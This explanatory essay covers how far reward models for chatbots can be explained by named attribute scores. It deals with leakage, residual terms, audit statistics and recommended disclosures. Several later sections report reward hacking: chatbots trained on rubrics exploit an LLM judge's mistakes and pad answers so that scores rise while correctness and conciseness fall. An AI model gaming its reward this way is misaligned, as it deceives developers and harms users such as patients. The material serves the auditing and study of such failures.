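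In the earlier hotel case, the verbosity score did measure length, but its weight was wrong. An auditor could have confirmed the score by counting words. Here the score itself is wrong, and the auditor would need a plumber's help to discover the error.

### When the reward depends only on named scores

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) presents the clearest example of a reward model with no residual term. A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-readable concepts, then computes its output from those predictions alone. Here the concepts are ten attributes, including correctness, verbosity, honesty and readability, and a small network sets their weights for each prompt. GPT-4o supplied the labels by comparing pairs of UltraFeedback responses on every attribute.

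This reward model can't show how much of a holistic preference ten attributes miss, because Laguna and colleagues calculated the preference labels as a weighted sum of the same ten attributes. The experiment is more informative about whether each score measures the attribute it is named after. The researchers compared several ways of choosing which attribute labels to collect. The best one improved the accuracy of the attribute scores much faster than random selection did, but preference accuracy was about the same with every method. A reward model's accuracy on preferences is therefore a poor check on its attribute scores.

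The formula has no residual, but the attribute scores could still carry information about preferences beyond the named attributes, because training put equal weight on matching the preferences and matching the attribute labels. The researchers guarded against another source of leakage by using internal representations from Llama 2, which Meta released before UltraFeedback existed. When they switched to Llama 3 8B, whose training data probably included UltraFeedback, the representations already correlated strongly with the attributes, and more attribute labels barely helped. They criticize ArmoRM for starting from a model already trained on the same preference data and for not evaluating its attribute scores individually.

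*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that standard concept bottlenecks don't block extra information. Because the scores are continuous, the difference between 0.71 and 0.78 can encode other information even if both mean "probably present". Hard concept bottlenecks prevent most of this by rounding each prediction to yes or no before the final step.

Rounding reduces accuracy when the list is incomplete, as experiments with image models show. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify 200 species of birds and 50 kinds of animals from attributes such as wing color. They then removed most of the attributes and trained the networks again. The table shows the percentage of images each model classified correctly.

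| Model | Birds, 112 attributes | Birds, 22 attributes | Animals, 85 attributes | Animals, 9 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no attributes, no residual | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Attributes and a residual | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Unrestricted network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Linear classifier given the true attributes | 100.0 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 76.2 |

With the full lists, the residual adds about two points for birds and half a point for animals. With the short lists, it adds 20 points for birds and 24 for animals. The gain for animals is mainly due to information missing from the short list. Even a classifier given the correct values of all nine remaining attributes would get only 76.2% right, so the model that scores 91.8% must be using information beyond those attributes.

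For birds, the true values of the 22 remaining attributes are enough to identify 84.9% of the images, but the model without a residual identifies only 47.9%. Most of that model's errors must therefore come from mispredicted attributes, which the residual makes up for. A residual may be large because the list is short or because the model predicts the listed attributes poorly, so its size doesn't measure how much the list leaves out.

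### What an explicit residual does to the named scores

A residual that can predict the answer by itself makes the named scores unnecessary. Marcou and colleagues tested this by replacing predicted attributes with their true values and checking whether classification improved. It improved when the residual had 20 numbers, but when the residual had 500, accuracy barely changed however many attributes they corrected, even though the model predicted the attributes about equally well in both cases. In a reward model, the equivalent would be an auditor lowering a response's correctness score from 4 to 1 and finding that the reward hardly changes.

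The researchers restored the effect of corrections by adding a second training penalty for mistakes the model makes when given the true attribute values. They also let a correction to an attribute update the parts of the residual that tend to vary with it. With both changes, and all 22 bird attributes corrected, the model classified more than 90% of images correctly. The true attributes alone gave lower accuracy, so the residual was adding information to the attributes without replacing them. A developer can use this method only if reliable attribute ratings exist, because training requires the true values.

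In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without a residual in a language model. Their model, Steerling-8B, predicts text rather than preferences. It splits its internal representation of each word into three parts: a weighted sum of 33,732 named concepts, a weighted sum of 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learned for itself, and a residual. The final step is linear, so the score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

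Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual from a smaller model. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations of a passage, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31. Guessing gives 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. The share of each prediction that came from concepts rose to 100%, but only because no other source remained. The researchers don't count this as an improvement, and they kept the residual.

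That 100% also isn't the share explained by named concepts. The researchers calculate the share as

(|named| + |unnamed concepts|) / (|named| + |unnamed concepts| + |residual|)

The share for the finished Steerling-8B is 87.6%, which counts both named and unnamed concepts. If named concepts contributed 2 to a prediction, unnamed concepts 5 and the residual 1, the formula would give 87.5%, even though named concepts account for only a quarter of the total. A similar figure for a reward model may also count unnamed parts, so it is worth checking what the numerator includes.

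Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, apply an explicit residual to rewards for a chatbot. An LLM judge grades each response against a rubric, whose criteria fall under dimensions such as factual reliability and communication style. A scalar reward model from Skywork gives the same response an overall score. The researchers then remove the part of the overall score that a linear regression on the rubric dimensions can predict:

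residual = (overall score − score predicted from the dimensions) / τ

Here τ is the standard deviation of the residual, which is what is left after the subtraction. The final reward gives the residual the same weight as each rubric dimension, so for a prompt with three rubric dimensions, the residual gets a quarter of the weight. Chatbots trained on this reward generally wrote better responses than those trained on either of the two rewards alone or on a simple combination of them.

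The result suggests that the scalar model's score contained useful information that the rubrics lacked. It doesn't show that this information is hard to name, because each rubric covered only two to five dimensions, and the residual also includes ordinary qualities, such as style, that a particular rubric omitted.

The calculation can also misstate the size of the unnamed part. If confident responses tend to be correct, the regression attributes the shared variation to factual reliability, even if the scalar model was responding only to confidence. This makes the unnamed part look too small. Dividing by τ makes it look too large. If the rubric dimensions predict 84% of the variance in overall scores, for example, the standard deviation of the remainder is 0.4 times the original, so the division magnifies the remainder 2.5 times, along with any noise it contains.

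Xia and colleagues also used the subtraction to examine the named dimensions. While one chatbot was being trained on rubrics alone, its total rubric reward kept rising and its communication style score stayed flat. Once they removed the overlap between dimensions, the part unique to communication style was clearly falling. The chatbot had learned to satisfy more criteria by adding redundant material, which made its responses less readable and less concise. So a score can hide a decline in the quality it is named for when that quality overlaps with others that are improving.

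### What *reward-lens* found inside ArmoRM

ArmoRM has no residual term, and all 19 scores come from a backbone that had already learned to predict overall choices. Any unnamed quality that affects its reward therefore has to pass through the named scores or the gate. *reward-lens* compares ArmoRM with a scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, using about 695 pairs of responses from RewardBench and some small sets of test pairs.

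One analysis identifies concepts as directions in the model's internal representation. For example, comparing responses that differ in confidence gives a direction in which the representation moves as confidence rises. The study measured how closely six such directions align with the direction that raises the reward, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The values ranged from 0.245 to 0.340 for Skywork, and from −0.052 (verbosity) to 0.080 (helpfulness and hedging) for ArmoRM. The alignment of two random directions in a space this large would typically differ from 0 by about 0.016, so ArmoRM's alignments are weak but probably not due to chance.

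Pushing the representation along a concept's direction changed ArmoRM's reward only about 1% as much as it changed Skywork's, but ArmoRM's rewards also span a much smaller range. The effects are similar when compared with each model's typical reward gap between the two responses in a helpfulness pair. One step toward helpfulness changed the reward by about 10% of that gap for ArmoRM and 13% for Skywork.

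The study also tested whether each model rewards superficial qualities. ArmoRM gave higher rewards to confident responses and to heavily formatted ones, while Skywork penalized them. Both models penalized sycophancy. None of ArmoRM's 19 attributes is called confidence, so the extra reward for confident responses could be leakage like that in the radiator example. But the study used only two pairs for each quality, too few to establish the pattern, and the test doesn't show which named scores raised the reward.

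Directions for different qualities also overlapped. In ArmoRM, the study found alignments of 0.341 to 0.954 between pairs of directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. At the upper end, a score for one quality would contain nearly the same information as a score for the other. The alignments in Skywork were similar, from 0.534 to 0.917, so ArmoRM's training on separate attributes had not clearly separated the qualities.

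The main finding is that an additive breakdown of a reward can fail to show which parts matter. The reward is exactly the sum of contributions from the network's 64 internal components. To measure each component's effect, the study copied its activity from the rejected response into the preferred one and recorded how much the reward changed. In ArmoRM, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.027, so the contributions gave no indication of which components mattered. In Skywork, it averaged −0.256. Each average comes from just three pairs of responses. The components are parts of the network rather than named attributes, but the same gap could exist between an attribute's entry in a breakdown and its effect on the reward.

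The study attributes several differences between the models, such as ArmoRM's preferences forming in earlier layers, to ArmoRM's gated design. But most of the measurements of these differences leave out the gate, so they can't show that it is responsible.

### Testing a score for leakage

Measuring accuracy won't reveal leakage, since leakage often improves accuracy. For example, during part of a language model's training, Madsen and colleagues randomly replaced its predictions of named concepts with the true labels, which discourages the model from storing other information under those names. When they phased the replacement out completely in a trial, the model's performance on language tests didn't change, but an LLM judge's rating of how well the concepts matched their names stalled near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when they kept half of the replacements.

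A direct test asks whether a score predicts the outcome better than it should. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two measures using mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a reward model, leakage from the overall choice into a score would mean that

information(score, choice) > information(true rating, choice)

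The other measure makes the same comparison between two attributes, and can detect, for example, a correctness score that contains information about verbosity. Both measures need care when applied to a reward model, because human ratings are noisy and usually come in whole numbers. A score that smooths out the noise can predict choices better than a single person's rating even when there is no leakage. Comparing the score with the average of many independent ratings would be fairer.

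A low result isn't always reassuring. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four kinds of image model, and one of them, ECBM, scored almost zero on each because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts didn't leak because they weren't used, which also means they couldn't explain its predictions.

Another test uses attributes that should be irrelevant. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes an image model that encoded the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because the team helped it predict whether the person was male. Researchers can catch this by predicting the target label from unrelated concepts alone. If the model's scores for those concepts predict it better than the concepts' true labels do, the scores contain extra information.

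ArmoRM is well suited to this test because it scores every response for code readability, even a wedding toast. If that score predicts which toast people prefer, it must be measuring something besides code readability. This would not necessarily be a fault in the model, since people who rate code and people who choose toasts may both like short sentences. The tester should therefore also check whether human readability ratings predict the same choices.

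The most informative test changes one quality and holds the rest fixed. For example, a language model can rewrite a cautious reply to sound confident, and the tester can check whether the correctness score rises. But rewriting usually changes other things too, such as typos. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solve this by rewriting twice. Suppose a cautious reply with typos has a reward of 2.0. A confident rewrite, which also fixes the typos, gets 2.9, and a second rewrite that makes the reply cautious again gets 2.6. The 0.9 difference between the original and the first rewrite includes the effect of fixing the typos. Neither rewrite has typos, so the 0.3 difference between them is a better estimate of the effect of confidence.

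Rewriting a response to change one quality can also change ArmoRM's reward in unintended ways. When Reber and colleagues reversed the sentiment of HH-RLHF responses and then reversed it back, the rewards did not return to their original distribution. Their method gives an unbiased estimate if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add the same amount to the reward whatever the quality under test. The first condition could fail for confidence, since a language model might delete accurate caveats to make a reply sound more certain, and this should affect the correctness score. A tester would therefore need to confirm that the two rewrites make the same factual claims.

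Reber and colleagues measured effects on the total reward. Applying their method to each named score would show whether that score responds only to its own attribute. *RewardExplainer* accepts a behavior as an explanation only if adding it raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a small explicit residual, a separate term for changes that all its rewrites share, which keeps the side effects of rewriting from counting toward a named attribute.

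### The argument that some leakage is harmless

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against the usual view that leakage is a fault to eliminate. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will be inaccurate, and people won't use an inaccurate model just because they can interpret it. The model therefore needs some information that the list leaves out. This leakage is benign if it supplies what the list lacks and stays separate from the part of each score that a person would correct.

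On the bird images with 22 attributes, a model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model designed not to leak. It predicted the named attributes almost as well, and its average accuracy was higher in a test that gradually replaced them with their true values. The two models also used the attributes in similar ways, sharing an average of 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species. This was about the same overlap as between two non-leaking models trained from different random starting points. These results required the extra penalty that Marcou and colleagues later adopted. Without it, the overlap fell to 2.0.

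This is good evidence that a model can use unnamed information without distorting its named scores. But in this example the unnamed information is stored in 500 separate values, so the result mainly supports adding an explicit residual. It offers less support for a reward model like the one in the radiator example, where the extra information has merged with the correctness score. Espinosa Zarlenga shows that some models with mixed representations still respond properly to corrections, but only with suitable training.

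Extra information that helps a model name the right bird species is useful by definition, but extra information that helps a reward model predict people's choices may not be, because people sometimes choose responses for qualities they would not endorse on reflection, such as unearned confidence. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage may help a model learn misleading shortcuts, but sets the problem aside because all neural networks share it. For a reward model, this is the most important case, because a chatbot in training will learn to use whatever shortcut earns a higher score.

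The way developers collect ratings can also make leakage hard to avoid. To explain why it helps to train attribute scores and an overall score on one backbone, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues assume that errors in the attribute ratings tend to go in the same direction as errors in the overall preference labels. A halo effect would produce this pattern. A model that reproduces such ratings perfectly will still have a mislabeled score, and tests that treat the ratings as the truth won't detect the problem.

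## How much the unexplained part limits an audit

A list of attributes that explains only part of a reward can still help an auditor, depending on what she wants to know. If she is checking the reward model behind a pharmacy's chatbot, she might ask whether the model rewards a particular fault, why it preferred one reply to another, or whether it rewards anything that isn't on the list.

| Question | What an answer requires | Can a partial list answer it? |
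|---|---|---|
| Does the model reward a known fault, such as flattery? | A test that changes only that fault | Yes |
| Why did this reply beat that one? | Named scores that outweigh the residual for these two replies | Sometimes |
| Does the model reward anything that isn't on the list? | A search over every quality a reply could have | No |

### What a partial list can answer

An auditor can test for a known fault by varying only that fault, without explaining the rest of the reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolates features this way and compares the preferences of reward models and LLM judges with people's. The models preferred the more structured response 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. For vagueness and jargon, their preferences differed from people's in more than half of cases.

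Such experiments also work on scalar models, but a decomposed model helps to locate the cause. If flattery raises the reward, the auditor can see whether the increase appears under "helpfulness" or "correctness", and the developer can retrain that score or lower its weight.

No list of attributes can show that a model rewards nothing outside the list. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that known problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence remained. They also discovered biases toward the styles of particular language models and toward the order of answers. An audit limited to the known problems would have missed these two new biases.

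A broader search has the same limitation. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for surface features, such as length and the number of list items, that distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. In RewardBench 2's Precise Instruction Following category, none of 95 candidate features was statistically significant. A null result like this is weak evidence that no pattern exists, because the search can miss surface patterns that its features can't capture. The correct responses in that category do differ from the others, because they obey a constraint that the others break.

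An explicit residual would reveal that something is missing but not what it is, and leaking scores would hide even that.

### How often the residual decides the winner

For any two responses to the same prompt, let N be the difference between their combined named scores and U the difference between their residuals. The total difference in reward is N + U. Let R² be the share of the variance of total differences that comes from N. If N and U are independent and each follows a normal distribution centered on zero, the named part points to the wrong winner with probability

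P(wrong winner) = arccos(√R²) / π

This follows from plotting each pair of responses as a point, with N on the horizontal axis and U on the vertical axis, each divided by its standard deviation. The points form a circular cloud, so a wedge with its tip at the center contains a share of the points proportional to its angle. One line through the center separates the pairs by the sign of N, and another by the sign of N + U. The angle between these lines is θ, where cos θ = √R². The named part and the total have opposite signs in the two opposite wedges between the lines, which contain 2θ/2π = θ/π of the points.

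| R² | Named part points to the wrong winner | Residual is larger than the named part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7% | 14% |
| 0.80 | 15% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 50% |

The last column is twice the middle one because a larger residual is equally likely to oppose the named part or agree with it. At an R² of 0.80, the named scores pick the wrong winner in 15% of comparisons. In another 15%, they pick the right winner but account for less than half of the gap. A list that explains 80% of the variance therefore gives the main reason for the result in only about 70% of comparisons. (The 15% is unrelated to the 14.5% of cases in which LLM judges agreed on the attributes but not on the winner.)

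The auditor can improve on these averages when she examines a particular pair. Suppose the residual differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance that the residual reverses the result is about 2% if the named scores favor one reply by 1.0, and 31% if they favor it by 0.25. A breakdown is fairly trustworthy when the gap in named scores is large but nearly useless when it is small, so it should come with the typical size of the residual.

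A single R² can also hide where a list fails. Pairs in which one reply is plainly wrong have large reward gaps, and large gaps account for most of the variance. A correctness score might explain nearly all of those gaps but almost none of the difference between two good replies. Developers should report R² separately for different kinds of prompt and for close pairs.

### Why an explained share is not an R²

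The explained share described earlier compares gains in AUC, and it can't go into this formula directly. If equal numbers of choices favor the first and second response, and everything follows a normal distribution, then

AUC = 0.5 + (2/π) × arcsin(ρ/√2)

Here ρ is the correlation between a model's score and the strength of the person's preference, including noise. The attribute model's ρ divided by the unrestricted model's ρ estimates √R². For Community Alignment, the features that Movva and colleagues discovered have an AUC of 0.687, which gives a ρ of 0.41. The reward model's AUC of 0.769 gives a ρ of 0.58. The ratio is 0.71, so the estimated R² is 0.50. The table applies the same calculation to all five datasets.

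| Dataset | Explained share of AUC gain | Estimated R² | Estimated rate of wrong winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 93% | 0.86 | 12% |
| PRISM | 77% | 0.60 | 22% |
| Community Alignment | 70% | 0.50 | 25% |
| Reddit | 65% | 0.45 | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.10 | 40% |

These estimates are rough because they treat the reward model as a perfect record of what people in general prefer, but they do show the direction of the error. Under these assumptions, an explained share of 70% and an R² of 0.50 describe the same list, though the first sounds better. That list predicts the wrong winner a quarter of the time.

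### Choosing the best of several responses

A list that often picks the wrong winner can still be good at selecting responses. Suppose a developer generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest combined named score. If the residual is independent of the named scores, the chosen response has an average residual, so selection neither improves nor damages the unnamed part. The developer gets the full benefit of the named part, and the expected gain over picking at random is

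gain from named scores / gain from the full reward = √R²

The ratio doesn't depend on n. With 16 responses, for example, the best is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the full reward has a standard deviation of 1 and R² is 0.80, choosing by the full reward gains 1.77 and choosing by the named part gains 1.58, or 89% as much. The developer would keep 97% of the gain at an R² of 0.95 and 71% at 0.50.

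Most of the wrong winners lose little quality, because they are almost as good as the responses they beat. An incomplete list may therefore be enough for a developer who only wants decent responses, but an auditor who has to explain individual results needs a much higher R².

Both derivations assume that the remainder is independent of the named scores. When researchers fit the named part by linear regression, the remainder is automatically uncorrelated with those scores in the data they used. But the two may be correlated in responses that a chatbot writes after it has been trained to raise the scores.

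### How training can break the result

Suppose the hotel-booking company gives its chatbot one point for each useful fact in a reply, such as parking or breakfast times. Travelers value each fact equally. But after the fifth fact, each additional one makes the reply harder to read, which lowers the reply's value to travelers by two points. The company doesn't measure this loss.

| Facts in the reply | Named score | Unmeasured readability | Value to the traveler |
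|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | −6 | 2 |
| 12 | 12 | −14 | −2 |

Before training, replies contain two to four facts. The named score ranks them perfectly, so an audit would find an R² of 1 and no wrong winners. Training then pushes the chatbot toward replies with 12 facts, which earn the highest score in the table but are the worst for the traveler. The audit would have missed this problem because none of the original replies was long enough to be hard to read.

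Choosing among the original responses is safer. At an R² of 0.80, the named part has twice the standard deviation of the residual, so choosing by the named part still produces a net gain even when the two are perfectly opposed. The overall result gets worse only if the residual changes by more than it did in the original data, which can happen when training produces responses unlike any the developer measured.

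*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, proves a more general result. In its model, an AI system divides limited resources among several attributes that people value, but its objective includes only some of them. If the objective always increases with the attributes it includes, and optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. This happens because the system moves resources from the omitted attributes to the included ones. In a chatbot's reply, the limited resource might be the reader's attention.

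The theorem describes where optimization ends, and developers usually stop training a chatbot long before that. The harm also depends on how bad the minimum is. But adding the missing attributes doesn't completely solve the problem, because the objective can still combine the attributes wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to systems whose objectives include every attribute people care about, and identifies conditions under which such an objective can still be catastrophic, for example by giving its highest value to the state that people consider worst.

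### A chatbot that scored higher and got worse

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed named and unnamed qualities moving in opposite directions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, on about 12,500 medical prompts, each with its own rubric. An LLM judge checked each response against every criterion in the rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the response met. They ran a similar experiment with science prompts.

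They first measured how often the chatbot exploited the judge's mistakes. At regular intervals, a panel of three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A better judge therefore removed much of the false credit, but not all of it.

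The team then tested whether accurate grading was enough. They compared the original chatbot's responses to 500 medical prompts with those of the chatbot trained under GPT-OSS-120B. The panel of three models preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of the prompts when it graded by the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. The table shows the models' average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale of 1 to 7.

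| Quality | Original chatbot | Trained chatbot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A possible explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded adding content. An LLM classified nearly 13,000 criteria, and 90.2% of the weight was on those that rewarded a response for containing something, such as a particular fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% was on those that rewarded the absence of errors or other faults. During training, the share of the first kind that the chatbot met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

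Longer responses also contained more incorrect claims. For the same prompt, responses that met more of the criteria rewarding content tended to have more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. Much of the damage may therefore come from the chatbot saying more rather than becoming less careful. Mahmoud and colleagues describe these patterns as correlations, and they did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would stop the decline.

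All the judges in this comparison are language models, so the result doesn't show that patients or doctors would prefer the original chatbot. The models judging without rubrics also had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favors the original chatbot. The researchers trained each version only once.

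The effect was weaker on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The trained chatbot's overall rating was 0.24 points lower, and judges without rubrics preferred the original on 57% of the prompts with a clear winner. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, but the chatbot had not trained on them, so this comparison can't show whether better-balanced rubrics would have prevented the decline.

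The qualities that got worse were easy to name. The judges without rubrics rated relevance, conciseness and correctness separately before they gave an overall rating. A short general list would have detected most of the problem, which thousands of detailed criteria missed. The case is therefore strong evidence that worse responses can still score high on a list, but it does little to show that the lost quality can't be put into words.

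### Missing criteria or a poor sum

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what the rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes it more to adding up the criteria. In a weighted sum, a response can miss the most important piece of advice and make up the points with several trivial ones. One user in the study wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained chatbot replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which required the reply not to bury the referral in text.

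The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a smaller chatbot, on medical rubrics. They measured coverage (the score on detailed criteria like those used in training) and appropriateness (the score on physicians' criteria kept out of training). They then changed how the reward combined the criteria but kept their wording the same.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
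| Weighted sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Weighted sum, plus one criterion about staying on the question and suiting the user | 33.7 | 34.2 |

Grouping the criteria recovers about a third of the lost appropriateness, and scoring the list as a whole recovers nearly 40%, so missing attributes don't explain the entire loss. But some of the recovery from scoring the list as a whole may come from the judge taking into account faults that no criterion mentions.

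Adding one general criterion helps about as much as changing the rule. With both changes, appropriateness reaches 44.1, still ten points below the original chatbot's score. The added criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test, so this is a favorable test of naming what was missing. Length alone doesn't explain the loss. Halving the maximum length made responses 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only to 27.1.

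Two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the original chatbot's medical answers to those of the chatbot trained on a list of criteria, one in 66% of its clear decisions and the other in 94%. Both almost always preferred the trained chatbot for writing and leaned toward it for dialogue. They disagreed on science, where one chose the original chatbot in 1% of clear decisions and the other in 90%. So training on a list of criteria doesn't always make responses worse, and a check with a single judge can mislead.

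Xia and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in general chat. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which an LLM compares responses, their original chatbot scored 61.8. A chatbot trained on rubrics peaked at 70.8, then averaged 67.4 over the last third of training, still above the original. Its rubric score kept rising during that time, so it no longer showed which version was best. Over the same period, a chatbot trained on a scalar reward model averaged 77.1, and one trained on the rubrics plus the residual described earlier averaged 79.6.

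An auditor can look for some of these incentives before training starts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the original chatbot's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Removing the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The test requires someone to think of the right edits, but it would have shown the developer that padding raised the reward more than good advice did.

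### What a partial audit can fix

An audit can be useful without explaining everything, as the LMArena data show. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. When they read the examples with the strongest feature values, they found that the refusals were usually correct, but that voters overwhelmingly chose the other response, which often contained unsafe content.

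The researchers also used the feature to choose which pairs to correct. They swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, then trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B on the corrected data. Correcting the data raised accuracy in RewardBench 2's Safety category from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model trained on the uncorrected data had learned to prefer unsafe responses. Accuracy in the other categories changed by no more than the margin of error.

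This is stronger evidence than a correlation between a feature and people's choices, because the researchers changed the labels and the reward model changed as predicted. They didn't need to know why people disliked refusals or what else influenced the votes. However, 46.2% is still a poor safety score, as most of the reward models compared earlier score above 80%. The audit found and reduced one serious fault but did not show that the model was safe.

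A high explained share wasn't necessary either. In HH-RLHF, the features account for only 30% of the reward model's gain, but they still revealed that annotators disliked responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. A reward model trained on those choices might learn to penalize justified doubt. This kind of audit depends on whether the list includes the fault, not on how much of the total the list explains. Inverse Constitutional AI, for example, produced nothing about LMArena voters' preference for unsafe responses.

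Other researchers have used partial explanations in a similar way. *RewardExplainer* examined 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model and identified six suspicious patterns, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Retraining three reward models to resist such patterns improved their results on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy. Fein and colleagues reduced simpler biases by adjusting a model's internal representation with little labeled data, but other biases were harder to correct this way.

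### What developers should disclose

A developer who presents a list of attributes as an explanation of a reward model should report at least four things:

- the explained share, with the unrestricted model used as the ceiling
- how often the unnamed part reverses the choice that the named part would make
- the results of leakage tests for each named score
- a holistic comparison of chatbot responses before and after training

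The explained share should come with the accuracy of the ceiling model, and it should cover open-ended prompts separately from prompts with correct answers.

If a model has an explicit residual term, the developer can measure reversals directly by removing the term and counting how many winners change. This doesn't require the normal distributions assumed above. If the model has no residual term, the developer can compare its choices with those of a scalar model trained on the same data. Two scalar models trained from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs, so the developer should report how often they disagree for comparison.

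Leakage raises the explained share and lowers the reversal rate while making the explanation worse, so how far a developer can trust those two numbers depends on the results of the leakage tests. A developer who can't test every score could start with those with the largest weights.

The holistic comparison is the only item on the list that can detect a problem arising during training. People who haven't seen the attribute list should choose between responses from the original and trained chatbots at several points in training. With 500 independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a modest decline would be visible. Developers need to include users with relevant knowledge, because a layperson may prefer a long medical answer without noticing its errors.

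Model judges can grade the chatbot between these checks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading responses to unfamiliar prompts every 20 training steps, once with the training judge, which supplies the reward, and once with a stronger judge from a different model family. It tracks the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges, and the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the stronger one rejects. If the gap widens, the chatbot is probably exploiting the training judge. But both judges apply the same rubric, so they can agree even as the chatbot gets worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. At least one judge should therefore see only the prompt and the responses.
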